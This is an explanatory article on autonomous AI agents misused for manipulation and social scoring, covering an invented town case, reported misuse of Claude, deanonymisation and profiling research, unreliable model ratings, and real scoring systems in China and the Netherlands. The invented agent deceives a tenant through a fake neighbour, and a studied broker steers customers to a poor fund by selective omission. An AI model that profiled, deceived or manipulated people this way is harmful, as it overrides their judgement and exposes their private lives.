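# Misuse of autonomous AI agents for behavioural manipulation and social scoring

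## What agents, manipulation and social scoring are

An AI agent is a language model with tools and memory that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. Most users give agents ordinary work such as programming, research and shopping. But an agent can also collect what thousands of people post, judge each person and write to each one, so manipulation and social scoring, both old practices, now take much less work. Manipulation is changing what people believe or do by exploiting their biases, emotions, weaknesses or false beliefs instead of giving them reasons. Social scoring is rating people on their behaviour or character and then treating them according to the rating.

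In an invented case, a town council wants less opposition to a waste incinerator, and a contractor sets up an agent for it. Every night the agent reads the public posts of the town's 40,000 residents. It keeps a profile of each resident, a record of facts and guesses from several sources, covering street, employer, friends, mood and probable vote. From the profile it computes a "cooperation" rating between 0 and 100. This rating is a social score, because the council treats residents differently according to it. The threshold, the score at which the treatment changes, is 40, and the agent sends messages to residents who score below it. Marta, a tenant who has complained about the incinerator four times, has a score of 31. Her posts show that she worries about her lease, so the agent sends her a friendly message from a "neighbour" who does not exist, hinting that landlords dislike tenants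 who make trouble. Marta deletes her complaints. The agent records the deletion, raises her score to 44 and tries the same hint on other tenants. Her cousin Pavel has a score of 28 because the agent took a joke of his literally. He supports the incinerator, so he is a false positive, a person whom the system flags wrongly.

Parts of this already happen. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One user in China got the model to name ten private citizens for "control" after it first refused. "Control" could mean intercepting their petitions, coercive questioning or close monitoring. Another Chinese operator, looking for informants on Uyghur units in the Syrian army, had the model score candidates by how approachable they seemed, draft messages in the local dialect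 and give advice during the conversations. In both cases, unlike in the invented town, a person still stood between the score and the target.

### What an agent adds to a chatbot

A chatbot answers a prompt and then waits for the next one. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for autonomous agents, defines them as systems that keep their state from one session to the next, make plans of several steps, use outside tools to carry them out, and act without a human approving each step. The difference is one of degree, since consumer chatbots now have some memory and some tools too. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives an example from investment, where a language model can describe a trading strategy, while an agent can place the trades. A chatbot could have drafted the false neighbour's message to Marta if asked, but it would not have found her, sent the message, noticed the deletion a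 week later or remembered what worked.

How much an agent does unattended depends more on its configuration than on its abilities. Its tools determine what it can do, but an operator can set the same software to ask before every message or never to ask. Researchers grade this autonomy on scales that do not correspond to one another. *ASTELD* uses a five-level scale and finds that the agent software OpenClaw can operate at up to level 4, carrying out complex goals from end to end. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses a six-level scale and places the agents it studied at only level 2, because they sent email and managed files alone but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence and hand it to a person. For someone in Pavel's position, that limitation matters more than OpenClaw's level 4 rating.

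An influence operation is a coordinated campaign, usually with a hidden sponsor, to change opinion or behaviour. When people use AI to help them run accounts by hand, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) classes their work as an AI-assisted influence operation. This is not an autonomous system, however many accounts they run. One example is the Kenyan operator in Anthropic's report, who ordered political posts in batches of exactly fifty and meant them to look spontaneous.

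Agents replace labour, mainly that of analysts who read and file, writers who compose, and case officers who handle one target over weeks and decide on the next move. Analysts have been replaced the most. According to Anthropic, a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs that once had many teams of analysts is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Agents are also replacing writers, since the operator who approached people in Syria knew no Arabic. Human case officers remain for now. In the same operation, the model formatted the results for what Anthropic suspects was a handover to a human case officer.

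All of this comes from one company, which can see what users typed but cannot verify the staffing of an office in China. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, plays down part of it in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), saying that AI makes surveillance cheaper and more efficient but that governments still target the people they always targeted. That may be true of security services, which already had analysts, but it is less reassuring in the case of the town council, which could never have paid anyone to monitor 40,000 residents every night.

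### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does through communication, and most of it is harmless. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, classifies persuasion by whether it respects the target's ability to reason. If the council writes to Marta under its own name, with emission measurements from a similar plant and a link where she can check them, that is rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence holds up when she examines it. If the agent instead writes late at night, when her posts are most anxious, and dwells on how exhausting a fight with the council would be, that is manipulation, even if every word is true. The agent is practising deception, the kind of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief, if the false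 neighbour tells her an invented story about a landlord evicting two tenants over the petition.

Coercion reduces a person's options but leaves their reasoning intact, as when the council tells Marta that she will lose her parking permit unless the posts disappear. Manipulation, as the philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished it, leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

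*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) gives a medical example in which one model supplies facts for a healthcare decision that benefits the patient and another uses fear to push a harmful decision. The example combines two kinds of harm that Akbulut and colleagues distinguish. Process harm is the wrong of bypassing someone's judgement, and it occurs even when the attempt fails. Outcome harm is the damage done when the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for the person. Frightening a patient into a treatment that cures them is a process harm without an outcome harm. The distinction matters in law because the European Union's ban on manipulative AI depends on significant harm, and so on outcomes.

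*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows that philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins. Some define it as hidden influence. That fits the false neighbour well but fits nagging and guilt trips badly, since the target of a nag knows exactly what is going on. Others define it as trickery that leads someone into a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or misplaced attention, but this also excludes nagging, as well as plain peer pressure. A third account defines manipulation as pressure, which includes those cases but excludes the tricks. In 1978, Joel Rudinow proposed covering both by defining manipulation as either deception or playing on a supposed weakness, though nobody has then explained why two such different things share a name. His definition is still the most useful one for thinking about agents, because a profile is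 largely a list of supposed weaknesses.

It is harder to say whether framing is manipulative. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more readily when they hear of 90% survival than of 10% mortality, and the surgeon has to mention one of the figures first. Defenders of nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without forbidding anything) argue that deliberate framing cannot be manipulative if some framing is unavoidable. The encyclopedia entry replies that a man on a packed train is bound to bump into people, but that doesn't excuse him if he deliberately shoves a rival for a job out of the closing door. Agents strengthen this reply, because an agent can try forty framings on a whole town and keep the one that produces the most deletions.

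Selective presentation of facts raises the same problem. In an experiment in *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), people chose among three simulated funds with the help of an AI broker, which in some conversations had a hidden goal of steering them to a poor fund with a high fee. A broker could do this without saying anything false, by choosing what to mention and what to leave out, so a check for false statements would not catch it.

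### Social scores, credit scores and school marks

Institutions rate people all the time, and most ratings are not social scores in any troubling sense. The troubling ones use data from an unrelated part of a person's life or have consequences out of proportion to the person's behaviour. Either can be enough to bring a rating under the EU's prohibition, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains.

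A mathematics mark is based on mathematics tests, and a bad one means taking the course again. A traditional credit score is based on loans and repayments, and a bad one means being refused a loan or charged a higher rate. Marta's rating is based on her opinions about an incinerator. If the council also used it to decide how fast she gets a housing repair, the data would be unrelated to the decision and the consequence would be disproportionate. One problem can also occur without the other. A library that bars someone for ten years over one late book is using relevant data, but the penalty is disproportionate.

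A rating can become a social score when its use changes, even if its value stays the same. A landlord who asks applicants for their old mathematics marks, for example, has turned a school mark into a social score. Some lenders have done something somewhat similar. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) recounts how the company Lenddo sought applicants' Facebook usernames and passwords to compute a credit score from their social media. It cites critics who said that Lenddo refused credit to people whose Facebook friends had repaid a Lenddo loan late, which would penalise applicants for other people's behaviour. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, says that the two kinds of scoring use similar methods but different data, with credit scoring based on financial flows and social scoring on behaviour from many unrelated contexts. Górski adds that a good deal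 of current research on credit scoring uses social networks anyway.

A social score can be a number, a rank or a label such as "uncooperative", as long as it affects how someone is treated. Companies can do social scoring as well as governments. An insurer that raises premiums because of unrelated spending habits is doing it, although most people associate the phrase with China's social credit system.

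### The loop that joins them

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines an agent as a system that perceives its surroundings, reasons, acts, observes the consequences, and repeats this cycle until it reaches its goal or uses up its budget. When the surroundings are people, the cycle has six steps.

1. Collect. The agent gathers posts, public registers, bought or leaked data.
2. Infer. It guesses what nobody stated, for example that Marta rents her flat and sleeps badly.
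3. Score. It reduces the profile to a number or a label and compares that with the threshold.
4. Act. It sends a message, alerts an official or holds back a service.
5. Observe. It checks whether the person replied, argued, deleted something or went quiet.
6. Adjust. It changes the score, the next message, and the wording for people with similar profiles.

In step five, scoring and manipulation become one activity, because each response to a message is new data for the score. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) defines a swarm partly by this ability to adapt to human responses in real time. The score identifies whom to pressure, and the profile behind it suggests how. The operator who was recruiting in Syria had the model look for financial stress, family separation and ideological disillusionment, and singled out people whose relatives were still in Xinjiang, within reach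 of Chinese security services.

A score can also change behaviour without any message. *Accountability Capture* (2025) describes two ways in which surveillance controls people: by sorting them for targeted intervention, and by leading them to apply the rules to themselves because someone may be watching. The standard example of the second is Jeremy Bentham's Panopticon, a circular prison whose inmates can always see the watchtower but never know whether a guard is looking at them. Germany's Constitutional Court applied the same idea to data, writing that if a person is unsure whether anyone records unusual behaviour, "he will try not to attract attention by such behaviour" (quoted in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, 2025). The effect is not always bad. *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior* (2025), a theoretical paper, starts from the observation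 that the prospect of a good credit score may lead people to become more creditworthy, which designers of scoring systems often intend.

These arguments and models do not measure how much people change, but they do imply a choice for the operator. Fear of the score works only on residents who know or suspect that it exists, while the false neighbour works only on residents who do not suspect the neighbour. People who know about a score can also change what it measures without changing anything else. Marta moved her score from 31 to 44 by deleting four posts, but her opinion of the incinerator did not change.

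### Who does this, and what "unregulated" means

States are the best-documented users, perhaps because threat-intelligence teams look hardest for them. A municipal cyber police unit in China used Claude to monitor public sentiment, query a government surveillance database and write daily reports. Contractors build much of the technology. In Mali, a single consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform that covers roughly 25 million SIM cards. Companies sell profiling as a product or score their own customers, as Lenddo did. Fraudsters also use profiles, and Anthropic's cases include a network of fake dating apps, as well as party activists and exile movements.

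People often call such uses unregulated, which can mean three things. The legislature may never have addressed the practice, a law may exist but exempt the user (typically a security service), or a law may fully cover the user but go unenforced. Mali is an example of the third. Its law already requires a court order for the disclosure of certain surveillance records, so a new statute would not help. The consultant designed the platform to avoid that requirement, and it writes a dossier on any phone number without legal process. The EU's ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025 and its enforcement provisions since August of that year, but the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement action under it at the time of writing.

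Developers can fill some of the gap with their own rules and safeguards, meaning the refusals, monitoring and account bans they use to limit misuse of their models. These safeguards are much less effective on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run privately and modify. Klein told Axios that some actors moved to open-source models once Anthropic's safeguards or enforcement had caused them enough friction. Banning the consultant's account ended the design work but did not affect the Malian platform, which runs on local models on its own premises.

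In all these cases a person set the goal. A model that acts against its operator's wishes is a separate subject. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also separates the two, placing manipulation under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. The target can find it hard to tell them apart. The broker in the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues looks disloyal to the customer but is following its instructions exactly. Errors made in the course of misuse still count as misuse. The agent misread Pavel's joke, but the council had decided to let an agent judge him.

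## How an agent turns personal data into a score

An agent takes seven steps to produce a score such as Marta's 31 and act on it. It gathers text, links accounts to one person, infers traits, rates the person against a rubric, combines the ratings into a total, compares the total with a threshold and triggers a consequence. The agent treats the result of each step as fact in the next, so an early mistake can reach the end unnoticed.

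### Gathering text

In this step, the agent starts with a person's name, and perhaps their employer, and compiles a file of statements about them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent that does this and tested it on 30 consenting computer scientists. The agent writes search queries, rates each result for relevance, novelty and probable value, and opens only those with a high enough combined rating. It uses these pages to add, correct or delete entries in the file, then looks for gaps and writes new queries. Running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it collected about 96 facts per person in 21 minutes, and 93% of them were correct. Human experts took 18 minutes and found only 15 facts, but made no mistakes.

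Computer scientists leave an unusual number of traces online, so the team repeated the test with 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. The agent, now running on GPT-4.1, found about 68 facts per volunteer, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them when they checked their own files. One volunteer had posted from cafés near work, from a second city at weekends and from expensive restaurants in both. The agent worked out the volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough income, none of which appeared in any single post.

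At 93% accuracy, a file of 96 statements contains six or seven false ones. A namesake, an outdated page or a joke like Pavel's can each cause an error. When people write little, the agent has to rely on what others have published about them. Three quarters of the volunteers found information online that someone had published without their consent.

### Linking accounts to one person

Many people write under a pseudonym, so the agent also has to decide which accounts belong to the same person. Researchers call this deanonymisation when it reveals who is behind a pseudonym. They measure it by recall, the share of people who could be found whom the system identifies correctly, and precision, the share of its guesses that are right.

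*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent with web search could identify people from anonymised profiles. The test used 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn page, so their identities were known. A model first removed names, links and handles from their profiles. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67% recall), named the wrong person 25 times (90% precision) and declined to guess for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

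Larger numbers of accounts went through a fixed procedure. A model summarises every account, a similarity search picks the 100 closest candidates, a model chooses one or none of them, and a stronger model rates the confidence of the match. An operator who accepts only high-confidence matches gets fewer false matches but misses more true ones. In a test with 987 LinkedIn profiles, the procedure found 45% of their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, with 99% of its matches correct. The older method, which Narayanan and Shmatikov had used in 2008 to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, found 0.1%.

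People who have written more are easier to identify. In a test that used only film reviews on Reddit, recall at 90% precision was 3% for people who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more. Lermen and colleagues also note that users who publish their own LinkedIn page are probably easier to find than people who are trying to hide.

These attacks no longer need a specialist. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), agents running on GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 reproduced the Netflix result from general, plain-language instructions. *AgentDoxx* (2026) cites work by Ko and colleagues in which models inferred people's identities during ordinary analysis without being told to.

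The high precision figures mostly come from tests in which every person had a matching account to find. In the invented town, most residents have no secret forum account at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this case:

precision = πR / (πR + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have a matching account, and R is recall. M is the share of those people for whom the system picks the wrong account, and F is the share of people without a match for whom it picks an account anyway. When π is small, precision depends mainly on F. The team estimates that at 90% precision, recall would still be at least 9% if only one person in 10,000 had a match. But their test included only 5,000 people without a match, so the estimate holds only if the system made no false matches among them. A single false match would have made F 0.02%, and with 9% recall the formula then gives a precision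 of about 4%.

A wrong link does more damage than a wrong fact, because it brings a stranger's whole history into the file.

### Inferring traits

The agent now has text that it attributes to one person, and it infers things the person never stated. Chen and colleagues repeat a well-known example in which someone complains about waiting for a hook turn, mentions the price of a 34D and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A model infers that the writer is a woman of 45 to 50 in Melbourne. Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could infer location, occupation and income from such clues. Later systems, such as the agents in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), record whatever personal information they can find instead of working from a short list of attributes. Lermen and colleagues put the accuracy of those agents at 85–92%.

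A model's guess about someone's character is harder to check than its guess about where they live. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) explains that any psychological test has to be reliable, meaning it gives the same result when repeated, and valid, meaning it measures what it is supposed to measure. When language models infer personality, they do well on reliability but badly on validity. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave three models transcripts of interviews with 555 adults who had also filled in a short personality questionnaire. Repeated runs of one model mostly agreed closely, but no correlation with the questionnaire exceeded 0.27, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

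Marengo and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, found similar results with social media activity. Even after they combined results from several models and several points in time, the correlations between the models' personality scores and self-reports ranged from 0.18 to 0.31. A correlation of 0.31 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in self-reported scores. The models' scores correlated much more strongly with one another, up to 0.83 for extraversion, so an operator who checks one model's score against another's will usually find agreement, which is little evidence that the score is accurate.

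Questionnaires are imperfect too, and the models Zhu tested are well behind those of late 2026. Still, *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that language models cannot yet replace validated tests when much depends on the result.

### Rating against a rubric

A rubric lists criteria and describes what earns each mark. The agent gives a model the profile and the rubric and gets back a number for each criterion. Some of the best evidence on such ratings comes from school essays, which should be easier to rate than people because there are official criteria and human marks to compare with.

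Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 2,377 essays. On the Brazilian essays, which are marked from 0 to 1,000, the strictest and most lenient models' average marks were 219 points apart. The usual quality check would have missed this gap, because all 12 models ranked the essays about equally well. On the English essays, the models' averages differed by 15–33% of the scale, while those of two trained human raters differed by 1% at most. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, so a council that updated its software could lower residents' cooperation scores even if their behaviour had not changed.

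The same model can also contradict itself. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models 50 times which of two answers was better. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the model's own majority, and rewording the question without changing its meaning reversed the majority in a quarter of the cases tested. The test was hard because the answers were deliberately close in quality, but people near a threshold are close cases too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a model scored each of 312 computer-generated tables three times. The three scores matched for 69% of the tables, and the largest gap was 25 points. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that sensitivity to wording is much greater for images than for text, which is a problem for an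 agent that rates people's photographs.

An operator can reduce this noise by running the model several times and averaging the scores. Sunkavalli found that averaging makes a score stable but no more accurate, because a model that scores too harshly does so on every run.

Errors that fall on particular groups are worse than random errors. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models pairs of texts with the same content, one in Standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English. Every model rated the African American Vernacular English version less professional, by an average of 77 percentage points. All 19 also rated it angrier, and 18 rated it more toxic. The experiment used only 35 pairs of texts and one American dialect, so the gap may differ in size elsewhere. But the bias is relevant to social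 scoring because an agent scoring people on "cooperation" would be judging tone and anger.

Changing only the name in a text had much smaller effects, and on one question, employability, the bias ran the other way. All 19 models rated people with Black names higher than people with white names, by 3 percentage points on average, while the dialect lowered ratings by 31 points. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models against name discrimination because auditors can easily spot it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier work by Hofmann and colleagues, where models described African Americans favourably when a text named their race and negatively when only the dialect implied it. A system that penalises the dialect would therefore pass an audit that only swaps names. Ranking residents against each other could increase the dialect bias, since *Side-by-side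 Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports more bias when a model is given both versions of a text together.

### Combining the ratings

The agent turns several ratings into one number, usually with a weighted sum:

S = Σ wᵢxᵢ

Each xᵢ is a rating, and each wᵢ is the weight the operator gives it. Suppose the council gives each resident three ratings from 0 to 100, for the tone of their posts, their support for council projects and their record of paying bills on time. The table shows the scores of Marta, Pavel and a third resident, Jana, under two sets of weights.

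| Resident | Tone | Support | Bills | Score with weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | Score with weights 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 40 | 0 | 95 | 31 | 69 |
| Pavel, joke taken literally | 60 | 0 | 50 | 28 | 48 |
| Pavel, joke understood | 60 | 80 | 50 | 68 | 56 |
| Jana | 60 | 90 | 10 | 65 | 33 |

With the threshold at 40, the first set of weights flags Marta and Pavel, and the second flags only Jana, who likes the incinerator but doesn't pay her bills. The residents' behaviour is the same in both cases. The weights also determine how much an error changes a score. Misreading one joke lowers Pavel's score by 40 points when support for the council counts for half of the score, and by 8 points when it counts for a tenth.

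Data cannot show which set of weights is right, because that depends on what the council wants from its residents. Choosing the weights is therefore a political decision, even if a contractor makes it in a settings file or sets them all equal. The council could have software find the weights that best predict some outcome, such as who will sign a petition, but someone would still have to choose which outcome to predict.

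A sensitive characteristic can still affect a score after it is left out of the data. Górski notes that in credit scoring, seemingly neutral data can stand in for race or gender. Publishing the weights helps only partly. An applicant may learn that being 55 contributed 40% to a refusal, which explains how the formula worked but not why age should count that much. Górski argues that people need a justification for the weight.

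Some operators will skip the formula and ask a model for one overall score. The model then weighs the evidence in a way that nobody chose or can read, and an update may change that weighting. If operators ask for all the ratings in one request, a general impression can influence each one. When Sunkavalli had models rate each criterion in a separate request, this effect fell by about half.

### Applying the threshold

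The threshold turns a score into a yes or a no, so a small measurement error near it can reverse the result. Suppose a person's true score is 62, the threshold is 60, and measurements scatter around the true score with a standard deviation of 5. The threshold is then 0.4 standard deviations below the true score. In a normal distribution, about 34% of measurements fall below that point, so this person fails about one time in three because of measurement error alone. A standard deviation of 5 is realistic. When Sunkavalli's models marked the same essay repeatedly, their marks varied by about 43 points out of 1,000.

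Averaging four independent runs would halve the standard deviation and cut the risk to 21%. But if the model is also 10 points too strict, its measurements centre on 52. A single run then fails the person 95% of the time, and the average of four runs fails them almost always. Strictness caused much of the error in Sunkavalli's test. With a pass mark of 600, one model failed 56% of all the essays despite their passing human marks. Correcting the model against 100 essays marked by humans reduced these failures to 10%, but the model then wrongly passed 16% of the essays.

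Another problem appears when the operator is looking for something rare. A population of 1,000,000 might contain 1,000 true cases, such as people committing a certain fraud. A system with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% would flag 90% of the true cases and clear 95% of everyone else.

- It flags 900 of the 1,000 true cases and misses 100.
- It also flags 5% of the other 999,000 people, which is 49,950 false positives.
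- In total it flags 50,850 people, of whom 900, or 1.8%, are true cases.

Of every 100 people flagged, 98 are innocent, even though both percentages sound good. For half of the flagged people to be true cases, the specificity would have to be about 99.9%. A second check with the same error rates would raise the share of true cases to about a quarter if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. The mistakes of two language models may well not be independent, since Törnberg found the same dialect bias in models from nine organisations.

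### What it costs to rate a million people

Providers charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Chen and colleagues give the price of Gemini 2.5 Pro as $0.626 per million tokens read and $5 per million tokens written. An agent that read 20,000 tokens about each person, roughly 15,000 words of posts, and wrote 500 tokens of ratings and reasons would cost about 1.5 cents per person, or $15,000 for a million people. Gemini 2.5 Pro is no longer a leading model, but even at ten times the price, scoring a million people would cost $150,000. A human reading 250 words a minute would need an hour to read each person's posts, which would cost $20 million for a million people at $20 an hour.

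Collecting personal data costs more than scoring it. Chen and colleagues' agent spent up to $3 per person, so profiling a million people from scratch could cost almost $3 million. Human researchers at $20 an hour would cost about $6 million for the same number of people, though they would find far fewer facts. Operators who already hold the text, such as a platform, a security service or a council with its own records, therefore save the most. The amount of labour required no longer prevents them from rating everyone, and they can repeat the rating whenever they like.

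The cost of human review still determines whether operators can check the results. If a person spent 18 minutes on each of the 50,850 people flagged in the example, the review would take about 15,500 hours and cost about $310,000. That is twenty times the cost of rating the whole population, so an operator who wants to save money will be tempted to skip the review.

### Triggering a consequence

When the agent acts on a flag, it changes the data for the next round, and this can make a wrong score look right.

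Uneven inspection can make a score look more accurate than it is. Suppose that 5% of flagged residents and 5% of all others break a waste-sorting rule every year. Inspectors concentrate on the flagged residents and catch 60% of their violations, but only 10% of everyone else's. The records then show violations by 3% of flagged residents and 0.5% of the others. The score will seem to predict violations very well when tested against these records, because flagged residents appear six times as likely to commit one, even though both groups break the rule at the same rate.

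The consequence of a low score can also produce the behaviour that the score predicted. Pavel gets a message hinting that the council watches troublemakers, and he replies angrily. The agent lowers his rating for tone from 60 to 30, and his score falls from 28 to 19. He is now actually hostile to the council, so the original mistake is no longer visible.

A lender that turns someone down never learns whether that person would have repaid, so a mistaken refusal goes unnoticed. If the lender later adjusts its formula using only data from accepted customers, that data can't correct the mistake.

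Törnberg makes the broader sociological point that classification systems help to create and stabilise the differences they record. The strength of this effect varies between systems, but an operator can measure it by leaving a random sample of flagged people alone and comparing their outcomes with those of the other flagged people. Few operators have a reason to do this, because it means withholding the treatment from people they already believe are guilty.

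### The case for scoring

Scoring has advantages. Górski notes that algorithms make credit decisions faster and cheaper and help lenders extend more credit, and that financial firms also use AI to detect fraud. Defenders add that a model applies the same rubric to everyone, whereas moods, friendships and prejudices can influence officials. A model is also easier to examine than an official. Törnberg put the same pairs of texts to 19 models more than a hundred thousand times, which no one could do with the staff of a benefits office.

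The argument from consistency is the weaker one. A fixed model with fixed wording gives fairly consistent results, but Sunkavalli's models were also consistent in their bias, and even that consistency ended after an update. A model's bias can also affect more people than one official's. An applicant turned down by a prejudiced official may get a different decision from another official, but a model that mistakes a dialect for anger does so in every case, and other offices may use the same model.

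Scoring is easier to defend in fraud detection, provided the bank can check the result, uses relevant data and can quickly undo a mistake. A bank that flags a payment can call the customer and usually finds out within minutes whether the payment was genuine. Each of the 49,950 false positives then leads only to a phone call, and the bank learns from the answers how often its system is wrong. If the bank froze every flagged account instead, the same error rate would leave almost 50,000 innocent people without access to the money in their accounts.

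The town's cooperation score has none of this. The council never asks residents whether it has understood them, and nothing that happens later could prove that Marta's score of 31 should have been 60.

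## Scoring systems in use and the harm they have done

Governments and companies scored people long before they had language models. These older systems offer the best evidence of harm because courts, regulators and researchers have had years to examine them. AI agents make scoring cheaper, but they have much less effect on what happens to a family once an official believes the score.

### China's social credit system

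*China’s social credit score*, from the Berlin institute MERICS, describes a fragmented system that uses little digital technology and deals mainly with businesses. Many people outside China believe that the state gives every citizen a single score, which an algorithm calculates from camera and internet surveillance, but the report says that such a score "simply does not exist". Even the officials who run the system have struggled to define it. The China Story's *Is China’s Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* recounts that when researchers asked local officials in 2019 what social credit was, the reply was "Is it possible that you scholars can tell me?"

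*Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, from Stanford's SCCEI, divides the schemes into four types: blacklists for serious violations of the law, a state register of financial credit, commercial scores from technology firms, and city schemes that combine rewards and punishments. No national law unifies them. The government published a draft law in November 2022, but NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed it as not enacted in January 2026.

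The best-known blacklist is for people who ignore court judgments, typically by not paying a debt. Courts publish their names and identification details, and airlines and railways refuse to sell them tickets. By July 2019 the courts had listed more than 14.5 million people and blocked about 27.3 million purchases of plane tickets, according to Xinhua's *Chinese courts blacklist over 14.5 mln defaulters* (2019). China Daily's *China sees first decline in noncompliance with court rulings in a decade* (2025) reports that the number of people on the list fell in 2024 for the first time in a decade. The consequences are severe, but they don't depend on a calculated score. People are listed because of a court judgment and can get off the list by complying with it.

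The city schemes come closest to the popular image of social scoring. Chen and Grossklags (2025), in *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*, found 56 systems that score individuals, all launched between 2017 and 2022. SCCEI counts only 19. Part of the gap may arise because Chen and Grossklags include places such as Hohhot, whose system had no clear scoring method. On either count, most Chinese cities have no such score, but some of the existing systems are large. Hangzhou's has over five million registered users. None of the four systems that Chen and Grossklags examined closely disclosed its weights, so residents could learn that "compliance" affected their score but not by how much.

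Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, whose 2024 study SCCEI summarises, spent years studying a city of a million people that they call Meritown. Every adult there starts with 1,000 points. Under the 2019 regulation, 124 rules reward behaviour and 265 punish it, and the resulting scores sort residents into eight grades from AAA to D. Residents graded AAA get a discount on heating, and the police monitor those graded D. Much of the data comes from village and neighbourhood committee staff, who report, for example, how residents put out their rubbish.

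A third of the offences in Meritown were not already illegal, so the score gives officials power that the law does not. A defender could still say that it mostly reinforces the law, since the rest were already illegal. Seventy-one severe offences lower a resident's grade at once. Political offences are the largest group of these, at 25%, and most involve petitioning the local government, which is legal but unwelcome. The single total also lets residents offset offences with unrelated good deeds. A resident who abuses a family member loses 50 points and can earn them back with 300 hours of volunteering.

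The rules also favour urban residents. Rural residents face 28% of the penalties and get 6% of the opportunities for rewards, while urban residents face 12% and get 48%. A villager and a city dweller who behave equally well can therefore end up with different grades. Residents can appeal online, but correcting a wrongly recorded fact does not change a rule that gives villagers fewer chances to earn points.

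Company scoring is more widespread and more closely tied to ordinary regulation. Zhejiang province used a risk model to direct inspections and to sort about 2.65 million companies, 186,000 of which it put in the high-risk group. In the city of Changde, companies with the lowest grade cannot apply for government-funded projects. The law firm CMS advises clients that there is still no unified national score for companies, though the central government published a plan in April 2026 to create a unified evaluation gradually. A blacklisted company can ask the authority that listed it to review the substance of the decision, but a complaint through the national credit website leads only to a check for errors such as an expired record. Financial data is also a large part of the system. According to gov.cn, by February 2025 banks had issued loans worth 37.3 trillion yuan through a state platform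 that gives them credit information on small firms.

Beijing has recently tried to restrain local penalties and add rewards. Yicai's *以更有效的激励机制促进诚实守信* (2026), an approving editorial in a Chinese business outlet, explains that a national list of penalties from March 2026 is meant to stop ministries and local governments from extending penalties at will, and to keep one lapse from following a person for life. A second list, from November, offers more than 200 rewards, including perks from airlines, banks and internet platforms.

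Some European governments have tried schemes that reward good behaviour. Bologna introduced an app in 2022 that rewards residents for "virtuous behaviour". Swissinfo reports a worry that even a scheme without punishments could marginalise people with low scores. If a city gives its best parking spaces or shortest queues to high scorers, everyone else gets worse parking or waits longer.

### The Dutch benefits scandal and SyRI

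The worst documented harm comes from a democracy, the Netherlands, where parents pay for childcare and get part of the cost back from the tax authority as an allowance. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to estimate the risk that an application was wrong or fraudulent. The inputs included income and whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores by hand, but they began with a suspicion and could not see what had caused it. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

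The model only selected people for checks, and officials and the law determined what happened to them next. If parents could not prove that they had paid their share of the costs, or had made some other small mistake, the authority could demand back the entire allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019. Parents whom officials accused of intent or gross negligence also could not get a normal repayment plan. The model played no part in many victims' cases, because investigators who suspected a childcare agency treated all its customers as suspects. The model was therefore only partly to blame for the scandal, but it did send poorer and foreign applicants more often into a procedure that was very hard to get out of.

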